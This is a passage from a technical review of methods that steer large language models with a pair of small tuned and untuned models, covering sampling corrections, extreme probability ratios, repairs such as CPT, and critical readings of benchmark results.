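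Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show how much the two kinds of normalisation can differ in a real model. They gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, two openings, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of predictions to look for people who are both physicists and authors. A search program used the per-token version of this product to find 200 completions. The researchers then scored each completion once with normalisation at every token and once with the product of its two whole-text probabilities.

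As a test of which score better captured the intended meaning, GPT-2 also scored the completions after "My favorite physicist and author is". The text-level scores correlated with GPT-2's scores at 0.958, while the per-token scores correlated at only 0.090, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.24). The per-token version gave too much probability to completions such as "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan."

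The normalisers help to explain this. The normaliser for a product of two distributions is the sum, over all words, of the products of their probabilities. It is at least 0.81 if both prompts put 0.9 on the same next word, as they might on *Sagan* after *Carl*, but only 0.01 if both spread their probability evenly over the same hundred words, as they might after *a*. Per-token sampling divides by the normaliser at each step, so *a* gets a high probability for being a likely first word under both prompts, and the lack of agreement about what follows does not reduce it.

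This result comes from one pair of prompts in one small model. The search also picked completions that the per-token score already favoured, which narrows the range of that score and probably lowers its correlation. More importantly, the experiment only multiplied two distributions, whereas the steering rule also divides by a third. The normaliser of a bare product can be far below 1 even when both distributions are the same. In the steering rule it is 1 when all three models agree, so the gap should usually be smaller.

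Chan and colleagues' framework covers the steering rule. It allows any non-negative function of several models' whole-text probabilities, provided its sum over all texts is positive and finite, and P_L × P+/P− is such a function whenever S is finite. But their experiments tested the minimum, product, ordinary average and maximum of the probabilities, and did not test a ratio. Their results show what the correction can do for products and averages, but are only indirect evidence about steering with a small pair.

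### Correcting the sample with weights

We can't compute the text-level target, but we can draw approximate samples from it by importance sampling, this time over complete texts. Self-normalising the weights removes the unknown constant S.

If the texts come from the large model without steering, the weight is P_L × R / P_L, which is R. Only in this setting is it literally correct to describe the product of expert ratios as an importance weight, up to a constant, with the large model as the proposal. The target is the distribution that results from multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratios. It is neither the small expert nor, in general, the directly tuned large model, so calling the product an importance weight does not show that the target is a good one.

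If the texts come from per-token sampling, each text's weight is the product of its normalisers, as the formula for target(y)/q(y) shows. In the two-token example, texts beginning with *a* have a weight of 4.56 and texts beginning with *b* have a weight of 1. The steering program already computes the normalisers during generation, so the weights require almost no extra computation.

Weighting only finished texts is wasteful, because the program spends as much effort on texts that will end up with tiny weights as on the others. *Sequential Monte Carlo* uses the weights during generation. It starts with a number of empty texts, called particles, and repeats three steps:

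1. **Extend.** Draw the next token of each partial text by per-token sampling.
2. **Reweight.** Multiply the weight of each partial text by the normaliser at that position.
3. **Resample.** If the weights have become very uneven, draw a new set of partial texts from the current ones, with probability proportional to weight. Some partial texts disappear and others appear several times. All of them then get equal weights.

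When every text has ended, the program picks one with probability proportional to its weight. As the number of particles grows, the distribution of the chosen text approaches the text-level target.

Suppose we run this with four particles, two beginning with *a* and two with *b*. At the second position their weights become 4.56, 4.56, 1 and 1. After resampling, an average of 3.3 of the four texts begin with *a*, which is the 82% that the text-level target requires.

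A low normaliser can also be a sign that a partial text will be hard to continue. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) studies rules that forbid certain tokens, where the normaliser is the total probability of the tokens still allowed. In its example, no word may be longer than five letters. A model that has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" has not yet broken the rule, but it has almost no way to continue, so the normaliser falls close to zero and resampling replaces the text with a more promising one. Under the steering rule, the normaliser can also rise above 1, so resampling makes extra copies of partial texts whose prospects have improved.

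The same procedure is simpler when the target's next-token probabilities are known. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Emara, Barba da Costa et al., 2026) uses it to imitate an unsteered large model in less time. A small model drafts several continuations in parallel, and each token is given a standard importance weight, the large model's probability divided by the small model's. The weights need no correction for future tokens, because the large model's next-token probabilities already describe its texts exactly. Generation was 5.2 times as fast as running the large model normally, with accuracy within 3% of the large model's. Steering toward a text-level target is harder because the target's next-token probabilities are unknown.

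### How many texts it takes

The *effective sample size* measures how much information a set of weighted texts contains:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of texts when all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 when a single text has nearly all the weight. For the four weights above, it is 2.8. Programs usually resample only when it falls below a chosen fraction of the number of texts. Loula and colleagues give one third as an example, and Chan and colleagues use 90%.

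Long texts are difficult because they reduce the effective sample size. In the two-token example, a large sample of texts has an effective size of about 71% of its actual size. If a longer text contains ten independent choices of this kind, the share falls to 0.71^10, or about 3%, so 100 finished texts have an effective size of about three.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), cited by Loula and colleagues, showed that the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the proposal. If each token adds 0.01 to this divergence, a 500-token text reaches 5 and needs about e⁵, or 150, samples. If each token adds 0.05, the total is 25 and the text needs about 70 billion samples, too many to run. For long texts, the weights are therefore useful only if per-token sampling is already close to the text-level target or if resampling keeps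 the weights from becoming too uneven.

In Loula and colleagues' experiments, resampling let sequential Monte Carlo do as well as weighting finished texts, or better, on three of four tasks with a tenth as many particles. But after many rounds of resampling, all the surviving texts may descend from one or two early ones, so the set contains many endings but hardly any different beginnings. *ReSight-SMC* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the particles into groups and resampling each group separately. Its target raises the probabilities of whole responses to a power. This target has the same gap between token and text, because sharpening each next-token distribution separately does not produce it.

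The running time is moderate for a small number of particles. Chan and colleagues measured it for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model writing structured data. The model alone took 0.33 seconds per answer, and combining two prompts token by token took 1.93 seconds. Sequential Monte Carlo took 4.62 seconds with 10 particles and 19.54 seconds with 75. Combining models with different vocabularies byte by byte took 76 to 155 seconds with 10 particles. Steering would need three models for each particle instead of one model with two prompts.

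### What the correction has gained

The clearest measurements come from tasks with formal rules. Loula and colleagues had Llama models write planning goals, database queries, data-analysis code and chemical formulas for drug-like molecules. In three of these tasks, a grammar ruled out invalid tokens at each step. They then added the weights that correct for per-token normalisation, along with resampling and extra checks such as running the unfinished program on a test case. The scores are accuracy, except for the molecules, which are scored from 0 to 1 for drug-likeness.

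| Task | Grammar at each token | Grammar and weights | Grammar, weights and extra checks | All of these and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning goals | 8.6% | 8.3% | 25.7% | 41.9% |
| Database queries | 55.9% | 59.7% | 61.8% | 62.0% |
| Molecules | 0.189 | 0.228 | 0.404 | 0.577 |

The first and second columns of scores differ only in normalisation, so this comparison is the one that matters for steering. The second column is 3.8 percentage points higher for database queries, slightly higher for molecules and no higher for planning goals. The larger gains came from resampling and from the extra checks, which supply new information. Loula and colleagues call the gains from the weights modest compared with those from the other parts, and suggest that per-token normalisation distorts less in these tasks than in ordinary prose.

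Lipkin and colleagues report better accuracy and shorter running times on five similar tasks. Much of their contribution is a way to estimate the normaliser without checking every token in the vocabulary. The steering rule doesn't need this estimate, because the small models score the whole vocabulary in one pass.

Chan and colleagues' work is closer to steering because it combines predictions from language models instead of applying a grammar. When the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 sorted words alphabetically under two prompts, the per-token product of its predictions scored 26.2%, the same as the better prompt alone. With 10 particles and weights, the product scored 28.5%, although the margins of error overlap slightly. Almost all of the improvement seems to come from the weights, since switching off resampling changed the scores by less than a point in related tests that used the minimum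 instead of the product. This differs from what Loula and colleagues found, perhaps because their checks could show early that a partial text had failed.

Other ways of looking ahead may also help. Tan and colleagues extend 16 partial answers by a block of tokens at a time, score each by its probability and by the ratio of its probabilities in the two contexts, and copy the best. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 64.0% on the competition problems in MATH500, compared with 57.0% for the same kind of search guided by the model's probabilities alone. But the method returns the highest-scoring answer it finds, and it averages the score over the answer's length, so it doesn't sample from the text-level target. The main comparison also leaves out per-token sampling with the same two contexts, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from looking ahead.

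### Which distribution should steering aim for?

The fact that a directly tuned large model writes one token at a time doesn't show that per-token sampling is the right way to imitate it. We can sample any distribution over texts one token at a time if we have the correct next-token probabilities. The tuned model's probabilities may already account for how its texts tend to continue, which is what the future correction would add.

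If the transfer condition from the small models to the large one holds for each token in each context, q equals the tuned model's next-token distribution, and per-token sampling reproduces its distribution over texts exactly. If the condition holds for whole responses instead, the text-level target equals the tuned model's distribution. Both conditions can hold only if the product of normalisers is the same for every text.

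Reward-based training favours the text-level target. If small and large models both reach the optimum for the same reward, the condition holds for whole responses. In the earlier mathematics example, training multiplied the odds of trial and error against algebra by 1.6 in the small model but by 0.76 in the large one. Per-token sampling applies the small model's factor of 1.6 to the large model. The future correction for each opening is the large model's average of exp(R/λ) after that opening, divided by the small model's average. It is 7.3/1.9, or 3.8, for trial and error and 9.55/1.18, or 8.1, for algebra. Multiplying 1.6 by 3.8/8.1 gives the correct factor, 0.76. By accounting for the large model's own chances of success, the text-level target removes an error that looked like a failure of transfer.

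Training by imitation can favour per-token sampling. Suppose the two-token example describes models tuned on texts whose writers choose equally between *a* and *b*, and equally between *c* and *d*. A large model that learned these texts perfectly would begin with *a* half the time. Per-token sampling does the same, whereas the text-level target begins with *a* 82% of the time, only because the untuned large model happened to like *c* in that position. (Both choose *c* too often after *a*, so neither copies the tuned model fully.)

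The example with the infinite sum also supports per-token sampling. No tuned model could satisfy the whole-response condition there, because the distribution it describes does not exist. The small pair's ratio acts as a reward that grows with every additional token, so using it to guide the sampling of whole texts would mostly make them longer.

Chan and colleagues found something similar when they checked whether approximating the text-level distribution more closely went with higher accuracy. It mostly did for products and minimums, but not for averages and maximums. A closer approximation helps only if the target distribution is better than the output of the method that uses less compute.

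For a steering pair, one could test this on a model small enough to tune directly. At a few positions, the untuned version would write some continuations after each of the leading candidate tokens. Multiplying the expert ratios along each continuation and averaging the products for each token would estimate F. If multiplying the steered probabilities by F brings them closer to the tuned model's, the text-level target is better for that kind of training. If it moves them further away, the extra computation would make the imitation worse.

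## Extreme ratios, other sources of error, and repairs

The result depends on the expert ratio whether a program normalises at every token or once per text. This ratio is least reliable for rare tokens, because both small models assign them tiny probabilities, and a tiny error in the denominator can change the ratio by a large factor.

### Small errors, large ratios

Suppose the small baseline should give a token a probability of 0.00005 but gives it 0.0000001. If the small expert gives the token 0.0001, the ratio is 1,000 when it should be 2. The same absolute error on a token with a baseline probability of 0.3 would change its ratio by less than 0.02%.

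If the large model gives the rare token a probability of 0.001, and the other tokens have ratios of about 1, the steered probabilities are:

| Strength α | With the correct ratio of 2 | With the ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 0.20% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.40% | 99.9% |

The ratio is too large by a factor of 500. The rule raises that factor to the power α, the steering strength, so the error becomes a factor of about 22 at a strength of 0.5 and 250,000 at 2. A twofold error becomes fourfold at a strength of 2.0 and about ninefold at 3.2, the two strengths used in DExperts.

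Training does little to correct such errors. The training loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives a token a probability of one in a million, when the correct probability is one in 100,000, raises its average loss in that context by only about 0.000014. Fine-tuning sets are also small. If a set has 10,000 positions where a one-in-100,000 token could follow, the token will probably not appear at any of them. Its probability after fine-tuning then depends mostly on side effects of what the model learned about other tokens.

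The damage is often limited because the small expert starts as a copy of the baseline and inherits many of its errors, which cancel in the ratio. Low probabilities from the large model also limit the damage. If it gives a token a probability of 0.00000001, a ratio of 1,000 raises this only to about 0.00001. An extreme ratio causes trouble only when the large model gives a token a non-negligible probability and just one of the small models gets that token's probability wrong. But a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so this can happen at many positions.

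Random errors also add up across the vocabulary. Suppose 2% of the large model's probability is spread over many implausible tokens whose log ratios should all be 0 but contain normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors are as often negative as positive, but exponentiating them gives the positive ones more influence. On average, the tokens' probabilities are multiplied by exp(α²/2) before renormalization, which is 1.65 at α = 1 and 7.4 at α = 2. Their share of the total probability rises from 2% to 3.3% at α = 1 and to 13% at α = 2.

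### The truncation test

Mitchell and colleagues tested a way to prevent extreme weights in emulated fine-tuning, using the regrouped formula in which p_L/p− is the weight on the small expert. At each position, they kept this weight only for the small expert's most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their total probability to exceed a cut-off such as 0.95. They set the weight of every other token to 1, so its score before normalisation was just the small expert's probability, and it remained possible. In the example above, where p_L/p− is 10,000, this truncation cuts the rare token's score from 1 to 0.0001.

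They applied this to Llama 2 models. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and estimated how likely a critical user would be to find it satisfactory.

| Cut-off | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

Mitchell and colleagues describe the improvements as mild, which is generous because errors increased at two of the three cut-offs. Each of their datasets had 256 prompts, so 0.300 and 0.289 correspond to about 77 and 74 errors, a difference of three, while 0.352 corresponds to 90. If errors occurred independently and truncation had no effect, the difference between two such counts would still have a standard deviation of about 13. The counts are also uncertain because, in a separate check, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer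 contained any error, although GPT-4 was right in most of the disagreements that the researchers examined.

If the increase at the lower cut-offs is real, a likely cause is that truncation also discards the large model's knowledge. When the small expert gives the right city a low probability, a weight of 1 prevents the large model from raising that probability. The natural way to truncate the expert ratio p+/p− instead would be to set it to 1 for all but the large model's most probable tokens, so the other tokens would keep the large model's own probabilities. Mitchell and colleagues did not test this.

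### Contrastive decoding as extrapolation

Large ratios can also cause trouble when the small models' probabilities are accurate. An analysis from 2024 by Chang, Peng and colleagues, in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, explains how this happens with two models. Contrastive decoding subtracts a small pretrained model's logits, divided by a number T, from those of a large pretrained model:

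score = s_L − s_S/T

Suppose that each token's logit lies on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size, so that a model with N weights gives it a + b log N. If T is above 1, substituting this for both models gives

s_L − s_S/T = (1 − 1/T) × (a + b log N*), where log N* = (T log N_L − log N_S) / (T − 1)

The second bracket is the logit that the line predicts for an imaginary model with N* weights. Contrastive decoding therefore extends the line from the small model through the large model to an even larger one. For the Pythia models in the experiments, with 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, N* is about 680 billion at T = 2 and 32 billion at T = 4.

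The extrapolation can go wrong when the small model already favours the right answer, a fault Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". Their example is a question about which animals can fly without a backbone, with a hint in the prompt that bees are flying invertebrates. Both models favour *Bees*, so its logit hardly rises with size. *Invertebrate* is a rarer word that is very unlikely under the small model but fairly plausible under the large one, so its logit rises steeply. Suppose the logits for *Bees* and *Invertebrate* are 10 and 4 in the small model, and 11 and 9 in the large one. At T = 2, *Bees* scores 6 and *Invertebrate*, the worse answer, scores 7. At T = 4, the scores are 8.5 and 8, so *Bees* stays ahead.

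To fix this, they extrapolate probabilities, which can level off, instead of logits. They fit curves to the predictions of several model sizes, then fine-tune the small model so that subtracting its logits from the large model's gives the probabilities the curves approach. The results support the diagnosis. On QASC, a set of science questions, the 6.9-billion-weight model had a perplexity of 5.70 on the correct answers when the prompt included the relevant facts. Contrastive decoding left it almost unchanged at 5.69, and the new method reduced it to 5.02. Without the facts, when the answers were less obvious, the two methods did about equally well (7.74 and 7.77, compared with 8.13 for the model alone).

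### When the same fault appears with three models

Steering does not displace an obvious answer if training did not change the small model's odds between that answer and the alternatives, because the large model's ranking of them then stays the same.

Trouble can arise when training raises a rival from a very low probability. Since p+ cannot exceed 1, no expert ratio can exceed 1/p−. A token to which the baseline gives 0.9 can have a ratio of at most 1.11, but a token at 0.0001 can have a ratio of up to 10,000. With invented figures for the question about flying animals:

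| Token | p_L | p− | p+ | Expert ratio | q at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bees* | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.13 |
| *Invertebrate* | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.84 |
| All others | 0.15 | 0.0999 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

All three models give *Bees* a much higher probability than *Invertebrate*, yet the steered model usually outputs *Invertebrate*. Removing tokens that have a low probability under the large model would prevent this only if the cut-off were above 5%, and a cut-off that high would also remove many good tokens.

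In general, the obvious answer loses to a rival if training reduces the small model's odds of the answer over that rival by a factor greater than the large model's odds raised to the power 1/α. Here the large model's odds are 16:1, and training reduced the small model's from 9,000:1 to 90:1, a factor of 100. The limit is 16 at α = 1, so *Bees* loses, and 256 at α = 0.5, so *Bees* wins.

The fault is more likely when the large model also serves as the expert, a variant that Liu and colleagues tried in DExperts. The new logit is then

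(1 + α)s_L − αs− = (1 + α) × (s_L − s− × α/(1 + α))

which is contrastive decoding with T = (1 + α)/α, apart from an overall factor that sharpens the distribution. At α = 1, T is 2, the value at which *Bees* lost in the first example.

Chang and colleagues suggest that linear extrapolation also describes methods whose two models differ in training data instead of size. On that view, a strength of 2 predicts the effect of twice as much training, assuming the logits keep changing at the same rate. The prediction overshoots if their change would level off in real training.

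### Choosing the strength at each token

Lowering α for the whole text would limit these errors but also weaken useful steering. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, choose a new value at every token. They assume that steering should move the large model's distribution as far as training moved the small model's, with distance measured by the KL divergence in both directions. The program tries up to 20 values of α and keeps the one that minimises

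(KL(q‖p_L) − KL(p+‖p−))² + (KL(p_L‖q) − KL(p−‖p+))²

The chosen strength is generally between 0 and 2.

This works well against the rare token whose ratio was 1,000 instead of 2. Its probability is tiny in both small models, so the distance between the models is tiny too. The program sets the strength to about 0.1, and the token's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2% instead of to 50%. However, the same strength applies to every token at that position. If training also made large, genuine changes there, the program will set a higher strength, and the bad ratio will raise the rare token's probability more.

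The assumption of equal distances can also make steering too strong. Suppose the large model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01. In the small model, training lowered the right answer from 0.5 to 0.2 and raised the wrong one from 0.5 to 0.8. At α = 1, steering would raise the wrong answer to only 0.04 in the large model, a much smaller change than training made in the small one. To match the distances more closely, the program increases α to about 2, which raises the wrong answer to 0.14. The program therefore steers a large model more strongly when it is confident, whether or not that confidence is justified.

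Fan and colleagues steered a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on five tasks covering mathematics, factual questions, general knowledge and summaries. The unsteered model averaged 29.9, while the fully fine-tuned model averaged 47.8.

| Method | With a pair of 1.1 billion | With a pair of 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Small expert alone | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 31.7 | 44.4 |
| Strength chosen at each token | 34.9 | 46.1 |

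They report that their method closed 96.4% of the performance gap with the larger pair and 72.9% with the smaller. But those percentages are the steered model's averages divided by the fully tuned model's average. If the gap is measured from the unsteered model's average, the method closed about 90% of it with the larger pair and 28% with the smaller, compared with 81% and 10% when the steering strength was fixed.

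Steering with the smaller pair also lowered the large model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 51.3% to 39.9% when the strength was fixed and to 48.3% when it varied. Choosing the strength took little extra time. With the 7-billion-parameter pair, 1,000 examples took 166 seconds at a variable strength and 158 at a fixed one, compared with 60 seconds for a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model by itself.

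### Training the expert with the large model present

Changing α scales the small model's correction but cannot change which tokens it favours. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CPT*, short for Consistent Proxy Tuning, change how the small expert learns. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the expert until its own predictions fit the training data. He and colleagues instead adjust it until the combined logits fit:

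s+ + α(s_L − s−)

The large model and the baseline stay fixed during training. The expert starts as a copy of the baseline, so at α = 1 the sum initially equals the large model's own logits. Each training step depends on how far the *combined* prediction is from the right token. Where the large model already predicts well, the expert learns almost nothing, which should prevent many unneeded corrections. Wu and colleagues used the same principle to fit their 110-million-weight correction to a larger model.

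He and colleagues used a pair of 7-billion-weight Llama 2 models to steer the 13-billion-weight model on six tasks. For direct tuning they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The table gives the percent accuracy on three of the tasks, which test trivia, difficult school science (ARC-Challenge) and common sense, and the mean over all six.

| Model | TriviaQA | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | Mean of six |
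|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, untuned | 36.8 | 53.9 | 35.7 | 54.9 |
| 7-billion expert alone | 60.0 | 47.2 | 75.8 | 70.6 |
| 13 billion, ordinary steering | 61.5 | 50.2 | 74.0 | 70.6 |
| 13 billion, steered with CPT | 62.8 | 55.9 | 76.4 | 73.0 |
| 13 billion, tuned directly | 66.6 | 66.2 | 81.9 | 76.5 |

On average, ordinary steering scored the same as the small expert alone, and on ARC-Challenge it made the large model worse than the untuned version. CPT beat both on every task. On average, it closed 84% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models, compared with 73% for ordinary steering. CPT gained much less on ARC-Challenge, where it scored ten points below direct tuning.

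This training requires the large model's scores for every training example, which is expensive if the model's owner charges for each query. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, replace most of the queries with estimates. They query the large model on a small set of examples that differ from one another in both their inputs and the scores the small baseline gives them. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for interpolating between known points, then predicts the large model's logits for the other examples. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and the program queries the large model when the uncertainty is high.

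Xie and colleagues report that their method matches or exceeds CPT's accuracy with 1.38% as many queries. Its average accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 55.9% for the untuned model. The method saves queries only during training, because the steered model still needs the large model's scores for every prediction.

### Learning the correction without a ratio

Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Reward Tuning*, train one network to produce the correction directly, instead of calculating it from two models. The network gives each token v a score g(v), and training adjusts the network until

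p−(v) × exp(g(v)), normalised

fits the fine-tuning data, with the small baseline p− held fixed. To steer a larger model, the program replaces p− with p_L. The score g(v) takes the place of log(p+(v)/p−(v)), so steering needs one extra model instead of two. When a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 network steered the 13-billion model, each token took 27.8 milliseconds, compared with 39.8 for emulated fine-tuning and 26.0 for the large model alone. With a 1-billion network and an 8-billion Llama 3 model the saving was smaller, 22.7 against 24.4 milliseconds.

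This method was about as accurate as emulated fine-tuning on tests of mathematics, instruction following and image recognition. This is unsurprising, because any fine-tuned model corresponds to some choice of g, and both methods learn from the same data with the same loss. Unlike CPT, this method trains with the *small* pretrained model in the formula, so one network can steer many larger models but is not tailored to any of them.

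Avoiding the division doesn't guarantee sensible scores for rare tokens, because the training loss is just as insensitive to them. Extreme scores still matter because they weaken the guarantee given by a theorem in the paper. If the new pretrained model is within a small KL divergence ε of the old one, switching to it changes the steered distribution by a divergence of order √ε. The theorem assumes that the largest value of exp(g) is at most a fixed multiple C of its average, and the guarantee weakens as C grows. An expert ratio averages 1 under its own baseline, so the rare token in the first example would require a C of at least 1,000.

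Chijiwa and colleagues also tried penalising uneven scores during training. This sometimes improved accuracy, but the best penalty varied with the task and the models, and they don't yet consider it practical.

Steering made untuned Falcon 3 models with 7 and 10 billion weights worse at programming. Chijiwa and colleagues attribute this to the 1-billion-weight model used in training, which had hardly improved at programming, so the network learned no useful correction for code and only added noise to the larger models' predictions.

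### Combining models byte by byte

All of these repairs require the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. The 256 possible bytes are the same for every model.

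The program ByteSampler predicts the next byte by listing the token sequences that could represent the text so far, including those whose last token runs past the end of the text. It then adds up their probabilities for each possible next byte. After "hypot", for example, sequences that spell *hypothesis* count towards "h" and those that spell *hypotenuse* count towards "e". The number of sequences stays small because a tokeniser normally splits a given text in only one way, so the program can discard all other splits. This relies on a property of byte-pair encoding, the most common way of building a vocabulary, and does not work with some other methods. The conversion is exact except for the small probability that a model gives to splits its tokeniser would never produce.

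Although the conversion is nearly exact for each model, combining the models byte by byte gives a different result from combining them token by token, because the program now normalises at every byte. In the film example, *boring* and *brilliant* both begin with "b". Each model gives that letter a probability of 0.9, so its expert ratio is 1 and the steered model also gives it 0.9. At the second letter, the ratio is 1/3 for "o" and 7/3 for "r", and after normalising, the steered model gives them probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The final probabilities are 0.30 for *boring*, 0.60 for *brilliant* and 0.10 for *long*, compared with 0.292, 0.583 and 0.125 under the token-level rule.

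Hayase and colleagues steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, which use a different vocabulary from Llama's. They tested it on GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU and AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended instructions, scored by win rate).

| Test | Large model alone | Small expert alone | Steered large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
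| MMLU | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.88% | 33.5% | 33.5% |

The mathematics result is the most impressive, since the steered model beat each of its component models by more than 20 percentage points. The MMLU gain probably overstates what the large model learned. The test included no worked examples, and the large model's unsteered score was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so much of the improvement may come from learning how to answer. On AlpacaEval 2 the steered model only matched the small expert, so the larger model added nothing measurable. Hayase and colleagues did not include a directly tuned Llama 3.1 for comparison.

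Generating text this way is slower because the program must make a separate prediction for each byte, and an English token contains about four and a half characters.

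## What the experiments found

Most tests of steering measure how far it moves an untuned large model towards the directly tuned version. The small expert's own score matters just as much to someone deciding whether to use the method, because there is no reason to run the large model if the steered model does no better than the small expert.

### Imitating chat tuning on Llama 2

The best-known results come from the 2024 proxy-tuning experiments, in which Liu and colleagues steered Llama 2 models to imitate the effects of chat tuning (here, instruction tuning followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback). The small expert was the 7-billion-weight chat model, and the small baseline was the pretrained model of the same size. They included no worked examples in the prompts and always chose the most probable token. The table gives the results, in percent, for the large 70-billion-weight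 model.

| Test | 7-billion expert alone | 70 billion, untuned | 70 billion, steered | 70 billion, tuned directly | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM (school arithmetic) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen (toxic continuations, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
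| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

The AlpacaFarm figure is the win rate against an older OpenAI model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The open-ended TruthfulQA score is the percentage of answers that two trained classifiers rated both true and informative.

Liu and colleagues report that steering closed 88.1% of the gap on average, although the scores in the table give 87.3%. Steering closed only about half of the gap on arithmetic. On open-ended TruthfulQA, the steered model did better than the directly tuned one, which raises the average. If we count that result as 100%, the average falls to 83%.

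The steered model scored higher on TruthfulQA because the classifiers rated 92.3% of its answers as true, against 85.8% for the directly tuned model. The two models' answers were almost equally informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage knowledge from pretraining, and that steering avoids this by leaving the weights unchanged. They may be right, but the 7-billion-parameter chat model also beat the 70-billion-parameter chat model on this test. Larger models therefore had no clear advantage, and a result above 100% is little evidence of how well steering imitates direct tuning.

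Replacing the untuned 70-billion-parameter model with the small expert, the 7-billion-parameter chat model, would close 76% of the gap by the same measure. Steering adds about 11 percentage points to that. Much of the gap exists because the untuned model struggles to address the question at all, as its 3.7% win rate shows, and any chat model fixes this.

Liu and colleagues also steered the 13-billion model with the same pair. They report a higher average, 91.1%, but the steered model was never more than 3.4 points better than the small expert. With the 70-billion model, the advantage over the expert was between 3.3 and 9.0 points on every test except ToxiGen, where the expert already had a perfect score. However, steering closed a smaller share of the gap for the larger model. On arithmetic, the share fell from 77% at 13 billion to 53% at 70 billion, because direct tuning improved the larger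 model by much more than steering did.

### Training for a single task, and for code

Liu and colleagues then imitated narrower kinds of training. They trained one small expert on 88,000 trivia questions with short answers and another on about 7,500 arithmetic problems with step-by-step solutions. For programming, they used an existing expert, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had been trained further on general code and then on Python. The code scores are the percentage of problems for which at least one of ten attempts would pass all the test cases.

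| Test | 7-billion expert alone | 13 billion: untuned, steered, tuned | 70 billion: untuned, steered, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.8 | 36.8, 55.9, 59.5 | 45.2, 62.7, 63.1 |
| GSM | 40.6 | 6.6, 43.9, 51.0 | 9.6, 53.9, 67.9 |
| CodexEval (Python functions) | 68.9 | 33.7, 65.7, 78.6 | 62.0, 70.7, 89.2 |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 53.6 | 26.2, 42.8, 56.9 | 43.9, 50.6, 67.6 |

The best result was on trivia with the 70-billion-parameter model, where steering came within half a point of direct tuning and beat the small expert by 6.9 points. TriviaQA accepts only an exact match with a listed answer, so a model must learn to reply with a bare name or date. Steering combines the expert's short answer format with the facts the large model learned in pretraining. The steered 13-billion-parameter model, which knows less, beat the expert by only 0.1 points.

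On arithmetic, the task expert raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 53.9%, compared with 32.0% with the chat expert. More than 99% of the steered models' solutions also ended with four hash signs and the answer, as the training solutions do, although the untuned large model had never learned this format. The ratio can therefore make a token the most likely choice even when the large model considers it very improbable, if the small expert gives it a high probability.

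Steering failed on code. The steered 13-billion model scored below the 7-billion expert on both tests, CodexEval and DS-1000, and the steered 70-billion model scored below it on DS-1000. The differences on CodexEval are small for a set of 164 problems and may be due to chance. The 13-billion model's 10.8-point deficit on DS-1000, measured on 200 problems, is less likely to be. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that general pretraining at a larger scale does not help a model already specialised in code, but this accounts only for a lack of improvement, not for a loss. The difference between the 13-billion and 7-billion pretrained models must have made the code expert less likely to produce some correct programs, perhaps by reintroducing tendencies that the code training had removed.

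The directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 89.2% on CodexEval, so a larger model can benefit greatly from code training, but it has to be trained on code directly.

### Which tokens change, and how strength matters

Liu and colleagues compared the 13-billion-parameter model's predictions before and after steering with the chat pair. Steering changed the most probable token at 13.5% of positions in arithmetic solutions, 17% to 18% in answers to instructions and TruthfulQA questions, and 24.6% in ToxiGen. The changes were most frequent at the start of an answer, but steering only the first few tokens did not work well because the untuned model then tended to repeat itself endlessly.

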